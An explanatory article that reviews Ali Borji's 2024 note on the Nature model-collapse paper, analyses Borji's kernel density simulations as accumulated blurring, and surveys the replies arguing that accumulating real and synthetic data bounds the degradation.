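# Ali Borji's 2024 note on the Nature model collapse paper

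## What the Nature paper claimed about model collapse

Ali Borji's *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* is a short preprint from October 2024 about a paper published in *Nature* that July. Borji (2024) ran a loop like the one in the paper, using standard statistical methods instead of AI models, and saw a similar decay. Borji concluded that the paper's results are "a statistical phenomenon" and "may be unavoidable".

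Model collapse is the degradation of successive generative models when each one learns from data that earlier ones produced. Language models had learned mostly from human writing. In the *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what happens once models have written much of the text on the web and later models learn from it. They claimed that indiscriminate training on such text does irreversible damage, in which the tails of the original distribution, its rare, low-probability parts, disappear. They called this inevitable even under almost ideal learning conditions, and argued that data from real people will therefore become more valuable.

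### Fitting, sampling and fitting again

A generative model is an estimate of a probability distribution from which one can draw new examples. In the paper's theory, one fits a model to M real data points, draws M new points from the model, discards the real ones, fits a second model to the new points, and repeats the process. Each round of fitting and sampling is called a generation, and the points a model produces are called synthetic data.

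The model can be very simple. A Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, has only a mean and a variance, and fitting it means computing those two numbers from the data. Borji used kernel density estimation (KDE), which assumes nothing about the overall shape. It places a small smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps:

f(x) = (1/M) Σ K_h(x − x_i)

Here x_i are the data points and K_h is a bump, usually a Gaussian, whose width h is called the bandwidth. A larger bandwidth blurs the estimate more. To draw a new point from a KDE, one picks a data point at random and shifts it by a random amount drawn from K_h.

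Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse the model starts to lose information about the tails. In late collapse it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. (Other researchers have since defined the term in conflicting ways.)

The Nature paper traces model collapse to three sources of error. The main one is finite sampling. A finite sample never matches its distribution exactly, and every generation draws a new sample. This error vanishes only as the sample size goes to infinity. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, illustrated this with ten million draws from a Gaussian whose true mean was 0. The estimated mean was still about 0.00025.

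Limited expressiveness also causes error. A single bell curve, for example, cannot fit data with two humps, however much data there is. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the second generation's data already have a shape that the model can fit. The remaining source is imperfect learning, such as a bias in the training algorithm or a poorly chosen objective, which would persist even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. The errors can compound or partly cancel. A more flexible model may fit either the true distribution or the noise more closely.

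### Why rare values disappear for good

The paper's clearest argument concerns a distribution over a finite set of values, such as the words in a vocabulary. If each generation copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, finite sampling is the only remaining source of error. A value with probability 1/M appears once on average in M draws, but with M = 100 there is a 37% chance that it does not appear at all. The next model then assigns it probability zero, and no later generation can bring it back.

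Common values can also disappear, because their frequencies drift at random and any frequency that reaches zero stays there. The process is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. It stops changing only when every data point has the same value, which eventually happens with probability 1. A value that starts with probability q has a chance q of being the one that remains.

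Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, simulated the simplest case, a variable with two values. They ran 25 chains, each starting with a probability of 0.2 for one value, and drew 100 samples per generation. In every chain, that probability moved toward 0 or 1.

Shumailov and colleagues extend the argument to models in general. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so any model has a finite number of possible states. If one of those states is a single point, the chain will eventually reach it. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because reaching that point could take more generations than anyone will ever train.

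### The Gaussian theorem

Theorem 3.1 of the paper covers continuous data. Start from any distribution with a non-zero sample variance. In each generation, compute the sample mean and the unbiased sample variance, draw a fixed number M of points from the Gaussian with those parameters, and repeat. As the number of generations n goes to infinity, two things happen:

- the fitted variance goes to 0 almost surely, that is, with probability 1
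- the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original distribution goes to infinity

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The usual picture is of two piles of earth and the least work needed to reshape one into the other. The Wasserstein-2 version averages squared distances, and for two one-dimensional Gaussians its square is simple:

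W₂² = (μ_n − μ)² + (σ_n − σ)²

μ and σ are the original mean and standard deviation, and μ_n and σ_n are those fitted at generation n. Under the theorem, the bell curve narrows to a spike while its centre moves away from μ.

Borji also used the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), which measures how badly a distribution Q predicts data drawn from a distribution P. It is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over that data. It is zero when P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P produces. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it doesn't depend on how far apart the values are.

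### Why the variance seems both to grow and to shrink

The supplementary material to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* contains a formula that seems to contradict the theorem, and Borji's note repeats it:

Var(X^n) = σ²(1 + n/M)

X^n is a data point from generation n. By this formula the variance grows without limit, and by the theorem it goes to zero.

Both are right, because they describe different variances. Var(X^n) is the spread across many repetitions of the whole process. Run a thousand separate chains from the same start, take one point from generation n of each, and Var(X^n) is the variance of those thousand points. It has two parts:

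Var(X^n) = E[σ_n²] + Var(μ_n) = σ² + σ²n/M

The first part, the average fitted variance, never changes, because the variance estimator is unbiased. The second part comes from the fitted mean, which moves at each refit by a random step with an average squared size of σ²/M. Over n generations these average squared sizes add up to σ²n/M, which accounts for all the growth in the formula. Shumailov and colleagues warn in the supplement that Var(X^n) gives no information about the fitted mean and variance.

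Within a single chain, however, the fitted variance tends to shrink. As Suresh and colleagues explain, each generation multiplies it by a random factor, a chi-squared variable with M − 1 degrees of freedom divided by M − 1. The factor averages exactly 1, but a percentage gain and an equal percentage loss do not cancel when multiplied. With M = 100, the factor typically differs from 1 by about 14%, and a rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the variance. This is a loss of about 1% per generation, or 1/M, so after n generations a typical chain retains roughly exp(−n/M) of its original variance.

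With M = 100 and n = 1,000, the spread across chains is σ²(1 + 10) = 11σ². The typical fitted variance is about 0.00004σ², so the typical fitted standard deviation is below 1% of the original. The average fitted variance is still σ² because about one chain in eighty has a fitted variance above the original after 1,000 generations, in some cases far above it.

The same minority explains the infinite distance in the theorem. As a chain's variance shrinks, its mean moves in smaller steps, and Suresh and colleagues show that the mean settles at a finite value that differs from chain to chain. For large M, around four chains in five settle within two original standard deviations of the starting point. The rest can travel so much further that the expected squared distance grows without bound.

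Single runs are consistent with this account. In the SAS blog post *Fit, simulate, fit*, the statistician Rick Wicklin follows two Gaussian chains that start with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 30. After 500 generations, the standard deviation had fallen to about 4 in the first chain and about 10 in the second. The mean had fallen by more than half in the first and barely changed in the second.

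### The experiments

Shumailov and colleagues also looked for collapse in models that learn from data in more complicated ways. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which combines several bell curves, to two artificial clusters of data. By generation 50 the model had lost the shape of the data, and by generation 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a point. They also trained a variational autoencoder, a small neural network that generates images, on handwritten digits. By generation 20 its output looked like a blend of all the digits.

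The language experiment drew most of the attention. It used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which was tiny even in 2024. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on wikitext2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, then used the fine-tuned model to generate training data for the next generation. They cut the original training text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the real one. They followed nine generations after the original model and repeated the whole experiment five times.

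The model generated text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step, rather than by sampling at random from its predictions. Beam search favours likely text and trims rare text by design, so the experiment mixes the effect of finite samples, which the theorems describe, with the effect of a generation method that avoids the tails.

The researchers scored each generation by its perplexity on real wikitext2 text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model predicts each token, on average, as well as a random guess among 34 equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity equals the text's entropy plus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, so a rise in perplexity on the same text means a worse match.

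OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real data. Then the generations began. In one setting the researchers kept no real data after the first round. In the other they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives these values from the paper's figures:

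| Setting | Generation 0 | Generation 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No real data kept | 34 | 53 |
| 10% real data kept | 34 | 37 |

For the first setting, Shumailov and colleagues reported "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This makes sense only as the size of the loss, though it sounds like a rise from a perplexity of 20 to one of 28. The original model already scored 34, and the axis of their accompanying graph runs from 35 to 60. The rise from 34 to 53 is 19 points, just below the quoted range. The 2023 preprint has the same wording and the same axis. Quoting "20 to 28" as perplexity levels considerably understates the damage. For the second setting they reported "only minor degradation", which fits the figures.

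Besides measuring perplexity on real text, the researchers had the original fine-tuned model score the text that later generations wrote. The original model assigned high probability to more and more of this output, which is consistent with the theory of vanishing tails. But a small but growing share was text that the original would never have produced, so the later models were also adding errors of their own. Much of the output was repetitive, so the researchers penalised repetition to check whether it was causing the collapse. Perplexity doubled compared with the original.

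The most widely shared example began with a prompt about medieval church towers. Generation 0 continued with a muddled but relevant passage on Perpendicular Revival architecture. Generation 1 shifted to St. Peter's Basilica "in Rome or St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires". Generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. This memorable example follows only one prompt through one very small model.

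### The limits the authors stated

The paper's claims are more qualified than its title. The theorems mostly describe the limit of infinitely many generations, while the experiments usually cover only a few. Shumailov and colleagues write that the rate of convergence depends heavily on the problem, and that complete collapse "may or may not occur". In the preprint, they had described the fine-tuned language models as showing "only early signs" of it.

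The Nature paper also reports that models can learn from generated data. With no real data, the ninth-generation model had a perplexity of 53 on wikitext2, far better than the untuned model's 115. Successive generations had lost some of what fine-tuning taught the first model but kept much of it.

The theory's most consequential limit is how it treats old data. In the paper's general set-up, each new dataset can mix a share α from the newest model, a share β from the previous generation's data and a share γ from the original distribution. The theorems set β and γ to zero, so each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data, a scheme usually called replace. The printed article mistakenly gave the condition as α = γ = 0, which would have excluded the newest model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected the line in *Author Correction* in March 2025.

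The caption to the paper's main diagram instead describes new data joining the old at each step, and presents this as what happens on the internet. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) makes the same point as an objection, that in practice new data add to the old rather than replace them. The *Nature* paper's supplement does test this case on a small scale, by fitting a Gaussian to the pooled data from every generation so far. The errors in the fitted mean and standard deviation stayed much smaller than when new data replaced the old. The supplement attributes this to the steady growth of the pool, but still describes the changes as inevitable, "although attenuated".

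## Borji's argument and how far it goes

Borji posted the note on 16 October 2024, twelve weeks after the *Nature* paper came out, and revised it eight days later. In the abstract, Borji accepts the paper's main finding, that repeated training on synthetic data leads to collapse, and sets out to develop "a theoretical understanding of the phenomenon".

Borji's argument relies on the simplicity of a KDE, which has no layers, no gradient descent and no training run that could go wrong. If even a KDE decays when someone fits it, samples from it and fits it again to those samples, the cause can't be peculiar to neural networks. It must lie in something every generative model does, which is to estimate a distribution from a sample and then treat the estimate as the truth. A better architecture would therefore not remove the problem.

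Borji's argument supports the *Nature* paper more than it undermines it. Shumailov and colleagues call the process "universal" among generative models that train on their predecessors' data, and two of their own demonstrations use bell curves and mixtures of bell curves. Borji was also not the first to repeatedly refit a simple estimator to its own output. Rick Wicklin had done it with a single bell curve for the SAS blog in July. Before that, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived error bounds for KDEs in such loops in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models*. Borji contributed simulations with a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the data, along with the code to run them.

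### The simulations

Borji started with artificial data from mixtures of Gaussians, a flat uniform distribution, and a Gamma distribution, which has a hump near one end and a long tail at the other. In each round, Borji fitted a kernel density estimate with Gaussian bumps of bandwidth 0.5, drew 30,000 new points from it and discarded the old ones. Borji ran this loop for 30 rounds and for 300.

Every mixture ended as a single bell shape. Borji compared later samples with the original using Wasserstein distance and KL divergence. The Wasserstein distance kept growing, while the KL divergence mostly levelled off. Borji took this to show how much the choice of metric matters.

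The second version of the note added a theory section on Gaussians, including the formula Var(X^n) = σ²(1 + n/M) from the *Nature* supplement. It also added a one-dimensional test with a smaller bandwidth of 0.1.

Borji ends both versions by expressing concern about model collapse and asking whether there is any remedy, and does not call the *Nature* results overstated in either. People who describe the note as a rebuttal may be reading "a statistical phenomenon" as "merely a statistical phenomenon", but Borji didn't write "merely", and the phrase "may be unavoidable" offers little reassurance.

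### What one round does to the data

Borji does not give the following derivation. It comes from reading the sampling step in the published code.

The code draws each new point by adding Gaussian noise with variance h² to a randomly chosen data point. Statisticians call this the smoothed bootstrap. (The ordinary bootstrap adds no noise.)

Let v be the variance of the current M points, dividing by M. Independent noise adds its variance to that of the points, so the fitted KDE has variance v + h². The M new points then vary slightly less around their own mean than around the mean of the KDE, which multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/M. The expected variance after one round is therefore

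v' = (1 − 1/M)(v + h²)

The two parts of this formula pull in opposite directions. Finite sampling removes a fraction 1/M of the variance, and blurring adds h².

When h = 0, only the effect of finite sampling remains. The loop only copies existing points, and the variance falls towards zero, as in the *Nature* paper's argument about finite vocabularies and in Theorem 3.1.

With a fixed bandwidth h above zero, the variance grows by about h² a round and would stop growing only near (M − 1)h², which is about 7,500 for Borji's main settings. The distribution can't shrink to a point, because a KDE is never narrower than one of its kernels. Shumailov and colleagues allow for such cases in their supplement. Their proof that the loop ends at a single point assumes a model that can narrow to one, and they note that approximation errors might otherwise prevent this.

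Borji's first mixture has a starting variance of about 8.2. Each round adds 0.5² = 0.25, so the recursion gives:

| Rounds | Added by blurring | Removed by finite sampling | Expected variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 0.01 | 15.7 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 75 | 0.5 | 82.7 | 9.1 |

Over 30 rounds, finite sampling removes about 0.1% of the variance, while blurring nearly doubles it.

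The blurring is also enough to explain the single bell. Two equally wide Gaussian bumps merge into one peak once their standard deviation reaches half the distance between them. The mixture's peaks are about five units apart, so they merge at a standard deviation of about 2.5, or a variance of about 6.25. Even if the original bumps had no width, 25 rounds of noise would add that much variance. By round 300, about nine tenths of the variance is accumulated Gaussian noise, so the final bell's shape comes mostly from the kernel.

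So the simulation shows repeated blurring, which widens the distribution, while Theorem 3.1 describes a distribution that narrows. In the *Nature* account, rare values disappear, but in the simulation, values that were originally rare become common. After 300 rounds, about a third of the points would lie more than three original standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 0.3% for a Gaussian with the original standard deviation.

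Blurring can also account for the growing Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions is at least the gap between their standard deviations. In Borji's loop, that gap is about 1.1 after 30 rounds and 6.2 after 300. The expected distance also grows without limit in Theorem 3.1, but there it grows because the mean wanders. The mean in Borji's loop typically moves by only about 0.1 in 30 rounds and 0.7 in 300.

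Finite sampling does affect this loop, but the noise hides the effect. Every point descends from one of the original 30,000, and in each round many points leave no descendants because no draw picks them. After 30 rounds, the current points descend from about 1,800 of the originals, and after 300 rounds from about 200. Without the noise, the sample at round 300 would contain only about 200 distinct values, even though its variance would have fallen by just 1%. This loss of distinct values is much closer to the loss of rare values in the *Nature* paper. Running the same code with h = 0 and counting the distinct values would have shown it directly.

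### A published version of the same result

*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) derives the blurring result differently, by treating each refit as a convolution, the operation that blurs one distribution with another. Blurring with a Gaussian of width a and then with one of width b is the same as blurring once with width √(a² + b²). After t rounds at a fixed bandwidth h, the effective bandwidth is therefore h√t. For Borji's settings, this is 2.7 after 30 rounds and 8.7 after 300. The table shows the squares of these values, 7.5 and 75.

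As t grows, the probability spreads so thinly that the density at any point goes to zero, and the model's average error on real data grows without bound. The proof leaves out finite sampling. The convolution describes the average over many runs, and any single run also has sampling noise. Even so, it shows that blurring alone can ruin a KDE.

Kazdan and colleagues also ran the loop on four standard toy datasets, in shapes such as circles and interlocking moons, with 10 to 1,000 points a round. When each new sample replaced the last, the error on held-out real data rose over 100 rounds. They point out that a KDE with too small a bandwidth could improve at first, because the accumulated blur brings it closer to the ideal width. Such an early improvement would be hard to explain by information loss from finite samples alone.

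Kazdan and colleagues do not cite Borji. Neither does *Position* (2025), a paper on the conflicting definitions of model collapse that also mentions fixed-bandwidth KDEs. Borji's note seems to have received no direct reply.

### The formula in the second version

The Gaussian formula that Borji added does not explain the one-dimensional test beside it. Borji doesn't report how many points that test drew per round. If M was 30,000 there too, the formula gives a variance increase of 300/30,000, or 1%, over 300 rounds. Blurring with a bandwidth of 0.1 adds 300 × 0.01 = 3.0 to the variance over the same number of rounds, which would quadruple a starting variance of 1.

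A smaller M would bring the numbers closer, but only by coincidence. With a starting variance of 1 and M = 100, the formula also gives an increase of 3.0. However, the formula describes the spread across many separate chains, which a histogram of one chain would not show.

The formula also assumes that each generation fits a Gaussian with the unbiased variance estimator. For a KDE, the spread across chains has a different and simpler form:

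Var(X^n) = σ² + nh²

Each point in generation n is an original data point plus n independent noise terms, so the growth from blurring does not depend on M, the number of points. Repeating the test with ten times as many points could show which kind of growth is occurring. The growth in the *Nature* formula would fall to a tenth, while the growth from blurring would stay the same.

### Why the KL divergence may have levelled off

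The listed code computes the KL divergence in Borji's simulations by sorting each sample into bins that span that sample's own range, then comparing the histograms of the original sample and a later one bin by bin. This is a problem because the same bin, such as the tenth, can cover quite different values in the two samples.

If a distribution keeps its shape but becomes twice as wide, its bins also double in width, so the two histograms look the same and the calculated divergence is close to zero. For a Gaussian, the true divergence from the original to the wider version is about 0.32. The code's result is largely unaffected by changes of scale and mostly reflects changes of shape.

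That would produce the pattern Borji reports. The divergence rises while the peaks merge, and once the data form a bell curve, further widening barely changes it. Measured on a common set of values, the divergence from the original would keep rising, though slowly. For two Gaussians with the variances in the table, it would be about 0.09 after 30 rounds and 0.7 after 300. The curve would still flatten somewhat, because at large widths this divergence grows only with the logarithm of the standard deviation.

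Much of the contrast in the note between the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence could come from the binning. This weakens the note's lesson about metrics, although the two do measure different things.

### What can be said for Borji

One reply is that blurring is also an estimation error. Fu and colleagues split the error of a KDE into the bias, which is the difference between the true distribution and a blurred copy of it, and the variation, which is the further difference caused by having a finite sample. A wider bandwidth increases the bias and reduces the variation, so anyone who fits a KDE has to trade one against the other. The bias dominates in Borji's loop, but it is as much a part of fitting a KDE as the sampling noise is.

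The bandwidth of 0.5 was also an ordinary choice. A common rule of thumb sets h at 1.06 times the standard deviation times M^(−1/5), which gives 0.39 for the first mixture. Applying the rule again in every round would make things worse, because the bandwidth would grow with the spread of the data. The variance would grow by about 1.8% a round, which compounds to a factor of 1.7 after 30 rounds and about 220 after 300.

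Statisticians can correct for the widening by shrinking each smoothed-bootstrap sample back towards its mean. This would keep the variance nearly constant, but the peaks would still merge.

The *Nature* supplement also supports Borji's argument. In it, Shumailov and colleagues analyse a form of density estimation with regularisation, a penalty that favours smooth solutions. They build the estimate from a limited set of functions and refit it to its own output. On average, each round shrinks the functions' contributions unequally, so that fewer and fewer of them matter, "even in the limit of infinite data". Their method differs from Borji's, but in both cases a built-in preference for smoothness degrades the estimate at every refit, and a larger sample would not prevent it.

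The image experiment in the Nature paper looks similar to Borji's merged mixtures. The paper describes the autoencoder's blended digits as "looking unimodal", or like a distribution with one peak. Borji's mixtures count as late collapse under the paper's definition, which does not require reduced variance.

The simulations support calling this "a statistical phenomenon" in the sense that ordinary statistical estimators decay too. They don't support the phrase if it means that the decay comes from finite samples, which Shumailov and colleagues call the primary source of error. With unlimited samples the recursion becomes v' = v + h², and the mixtures would still become a bell curve.

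It is also unclear how relevant this kind of blurring is to language models. In the *Nature* language experiment, beam search steered the output towards likely text, which is closer to the opposite of adding noise. The output also included a growing share of text that the original model would never have produced, which is a little more like a KDE putting probability where there was no data. Borji's simulations include no language model, so they cannot separate these effects.

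### "May be unavoidable"

Every experiment in the note uses the replace scheme, so Borji's test of whether collapse is avoidable covers only loops that have no way to correct themselves.

The same recursion would behave very differently if a tenth of each round's data came fresh from the original distribution and the rest from the latest KDE. The average number of times noise had been added to a point would level off at nine. In the long run, blurring would therefore add 9h² to the expected variance of a point, or 2.25 in the first mixture. Without fresh data, it adds 75 after 300 rounds and continues to add more.

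Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, finds a similar divide in a more general setting. In the long run, recursive training behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether an outside source also contributes samples, however small its contribution.

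## The reply that collapse comes from throwing data away

Borji's loop throws away the old data in every round, and the *Nature* paper's theorems assume the same. A group of researchers, most of them at Stanford University, think this step causes the collapse. They argue that on the web, a new model's output is added to the text already there. Unlike Borji, they call the threat overstated.

Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues posted their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, in April 2024, before the *Nature* paper appeared. They were responding to the 2023 preprint. They compared the replace scheme with accumulate, which adds each new batch of synthetic data to all the earlier data, real and synthetic.

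### Experiments with text, molecules and faces

The text experiments used small language models with GPT-2 and Llama-2 designs and 9 million to about 125 million parameters. The researchers trained them from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or the original stories plus all those generated so far.

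The table shows the test loss, the average error on real stories held out from training. For a language model, this is the logarithm of perplexity. The temperature controls how the model picks words. At 1.0 it samples from its predictions unchanged, and at 0.3 it strongly favours likely words.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
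| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama-2, about 125M, temperature 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Under replace, the small GPT-2's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth model, raising perplexity from about 6 to 18. At the lower temperature, the loss reached 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000. So replace is far more destructive when the generation method avoids unlikely words, and the beam search in the OPT-125m experiment may have had a similar effect. Under accumulate, the temperature made almost no difference.

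Accumulate also gives later models more data, which could explain the result by itself. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the training set grew just as fast but came entirely from the latest model. The fourth GPT-2 model then had a loss of 2.18, better than 2.39 under ordinary replace but clearly worse than the first model's 1.82. A larger dataset therefore isn't enough unless it includes the old data.

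The falling loss under accumulate is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model made one pass through its data, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps. In a variant with a fifth of the stories, accumulating four datasets lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Making three passes over the real stories gave a loss of 1.99 in fewer steps. The synthetic stories did no visible harm, but much of the improvement probably came from longer training.

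TinyStories is also an odd choice of real data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated it. Its stories are for small children and use a limited vocabulary, so they have few rare words or unusual facts to lose. This makes it an easy test of whether models retain the tails of the distribution.

The researchers trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. Over eight rounds, the loss stayed roughly constant when synthetic data was added to the earlier data. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the loss jumped at the first synthetic round and then changed little, whereas the word "collapse" suggests a steady decline.

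The image experiment used variational autoencoders and CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replace, the models eventually produced only versions of a single face. Under accumulate, the loss still rose, though much more slowly, and the generated faces became less varied. They still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that had them, but it rarely generated them unprompted. This is a small example of tail loss with all the real data still in the training set.

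### Why the error stops growing

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* explains the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs. The set-up comes from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe. One starts with T real data points whose y values include random noise of variance σ², and fits the weights by least squares. To make synthetic data, one keeps the same inputs and computes new y values from the fitted weights, with fresh noise added. The first model's expected test error, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is

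V = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Let w_n be the weights of the nth model, and e_n the error that the noise in the nth dataset causes. Under replace, each fit recovers the previous weights plus a new error:

w_n = w_{n−1} + e_n

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so their expected squares add up, and the nth model has an expected test error of nV.

Under accumulate, the nth model fits n datasets with identical inputs, so its weights are the average of the weights that each dataset would give alone. The first n − 1 datasets average to w_{n−1}, since that is how the previous model got its weights. The new dataset gives w_{n−1} + e_n. Therefore

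w_n = [(n − 1)w_{n−1} + w_{n−1} + e_n]/n = w_{n−1} + e_n/n

Squaring the last term divides its contribution by n², and the expected test error is

V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < V × π²/6 ≈ 1.645V

In the control with growing synthetic data, the nth model averages n fresh datasets from its predecessor. Each step then adds V/n, and the total grows like the logarithm of n. In multiples of V, the expected errors are:

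| Scheme | 10th model | 100th model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 100 | none |
| Synthetic data only, growing | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |

Nothing in the accumulate formula pulls the weights back towards the truth, so the first model's error stays for good. Later models add to it, but keeping the old data makes each addition smaller, until the drift practically stops.

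### How general the bound is

Critics asked whether the bound would hold beyond linear regression, which is a very special case. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended it to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts categories. In these models, as the datasets become large, the variance of the estimates after n generations is n times the original if new data replaces the old, and at most π²/6 times if the data accumulates. The same factors apply to the expected KL divergence between the true distribution and the fitted one.

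The proof relies on each error being small. With a large dataset, a fitted model differs from the truth by an amount of order one over the square root of the sample size, which is about the smallest difference that a sample of that size can detect. One can therefore calculate as if all the data were real and then correct for the small shift. The result is a sequence of Gaussian variables that follows the same rules for every model in the family.

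Dey and Donoho also express the bound in terms of data. If each generation's synthetic data is added to the earlier data, a model of any generation is as accurate as one trained on at least 6/π², or about 61%, of the real data alone. If the new data replaces the old, the tenth model is as accurate as one trained on a tenth of the real data.

The theorem assumes that the real data come from the family of models being fitted, so that sampling noise is the only source of error. Large language models meet that condition at best approximately. Dey and Donoho argue that the theory is still relevant because the top layer of most modern networks is a model of this kind, applied to features from the lower layers. In their experiments with such features on a standard image dataset, the loss rose more slowly when data accumulated than when they were replaced. But the theorem assumes that the distribution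 of the features stays fixed, whereas a language model trained from scratch learns its features from the same polluted data.

### The *Nature* paper's own settings

Kazdan and colleagues, an overlapping group, tested accumulation in three settings from the *Nature* paper: Gaussians, kernel density estimation and language model fine-tuning. They presented the results at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

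For a one-dimensional Gaussian with M new points per generation, they derived the limit of the expected fitted variance under accumulate:

σ² × sin(π/√M)/(π/√M)

With M = 100, this is about 98.4% of the original variance. Under replace, a typical chain would retain about 37% after 100 generations. In the accumulate proof, the nth fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(n²M), so the losses soon become negligible. Most of the 1.6% loss comes from the first fit, before any synthetic data exist, because the proof's variance estimate divides by the number of points, which makes it slightly too small on average.

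The mean also stops drifting. Its expected squared error approaches 1.6% of σ², compared with 1% for the first fit, so the ratio is again close to π²/6. The *Nature* supplement found the same pattern in its simulation with pooled data, and the formula shows that the errors level off.

The KDE results are directly relevant to Borji's note. Suppose a pool contains n datasets of equal size and has variance v. A new dataset drawn from its KDE has variance v + h², ignoring the tiny effect of finite sampling, but makes up 1/(n + 1) of the enlarged pool. The pool's variance therefore rises by h²/(n + 1). If each new dataset replaces the old data instead, the variance rises by the full h² every time.

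With Borji's bandwidth of 0.5 and first mixture, which has a starting variance of 8.2, the difference is large, again ignoring finite sampling:

| Rounds | Variance under replace | Variance under accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.7 | 9.0 |
| 300 | 83.2 | 9.5 |

Keeping the old points would have removed nearly all of the decay in Borji's simulation. The variance would have grown by only about 1.3 over 300 rounds, so the peaks would probably have survived.

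Accumulating data would not have removed the decay completely. The increments h²/2, h²/3, h²/4 and so on have no finite sum, and Kazdan and colleagues prove that with a fixed bandwidth the loss eventually diverges even under accumulate. They call this divergence very slow. Accumulate would need about 16 trillion rounds to add as much blur as replace adds in 30. Shrinking the bandwidth as the pool grows, in proportion to the number of points to the power −1/5, keeps the variance finite. This is the usual rule for choosing a bandwidth, so following standard practice would avoid the problem.

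In their experiments on four toy datasets, the loss stayed fairly stable over 100 rounds when data accumulated, and sometimes fell. They suggest that the synthetic points fill the gaps between the real ones.

Under replace, they write, the loss diverges whatever the bandwidth rule, and this is correct for any real simulation. An appendix to the same paper seems to contradict it by stating that a bandwidth that shrinks fast enough avoids collapse "in all cases", but that statement leaves out finite sampling. When each round draws a fixed number of points, shrinking the bandwidth towards zero removes the blurring but leaves nothing to offset the loss of distinct values, so the points converge on a single value.

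Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, Nvidia's set of about 12,500 instruction-and-response examples. Over ten rounds, the test loss climbed when new data replaced the old and stayed nearly flat when the data accumulated. The largest of these models has more than 200 times as many parameters as OPT-125m, so this experiment is a much better guide to practice than the one on TinyStories.

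### When a model can't train on everything

Accumulate can be unrealistic too, because the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first, and the computing budget may not grow that fast. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a scheme called accumulate-subsample, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a fixed-size random sample of it.

They ran it in five settings: the three above, plus linear regression and training from scratch on TinyStories. In each one the loss was higher than under accumulate and lower than under replace. It usually levelled off, but the experiments could not rule out slow growth later. Dey and Donoho simulated the scheme a million times over 100 generations, saw the error flatten out, and left open whether it converges.

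In the simplest case, estimating a mean from large samples, one can show that the error stays bounded. Each generation adds two kinds of noise to the pool, one from drawing the subsample and one from generating new data. The new dataset carrying this noise makes up only 1/n of the pool, so the pool settles down much as it does under accumulate. Each model then has the pool's error plus the noise of its own subsample, and its expected squared error approaches π²/2 − 2, or about 2.93, times that of the first model. Fixing the amount of training data therefore reduces accuracy about as much in this case as losing two thirds of the real data.

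### Whether anyone trains by replacement

This matters in practice only if real training is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Rylan Schaeffer says in *Comments on Shumailov et al* that it clearly is. Journalists had been asking how humanity could avoid model collapse, and Schaeffer objected that the question "presumes model collapse is a real and significant threat under current best practices". Schaeffer wrote that, on the evidence so far, it isn't. The *Nature* experiments discarded most or all of the data at each step and kept the dataset the same size, and Schaeffer thinks AI companies do neither.

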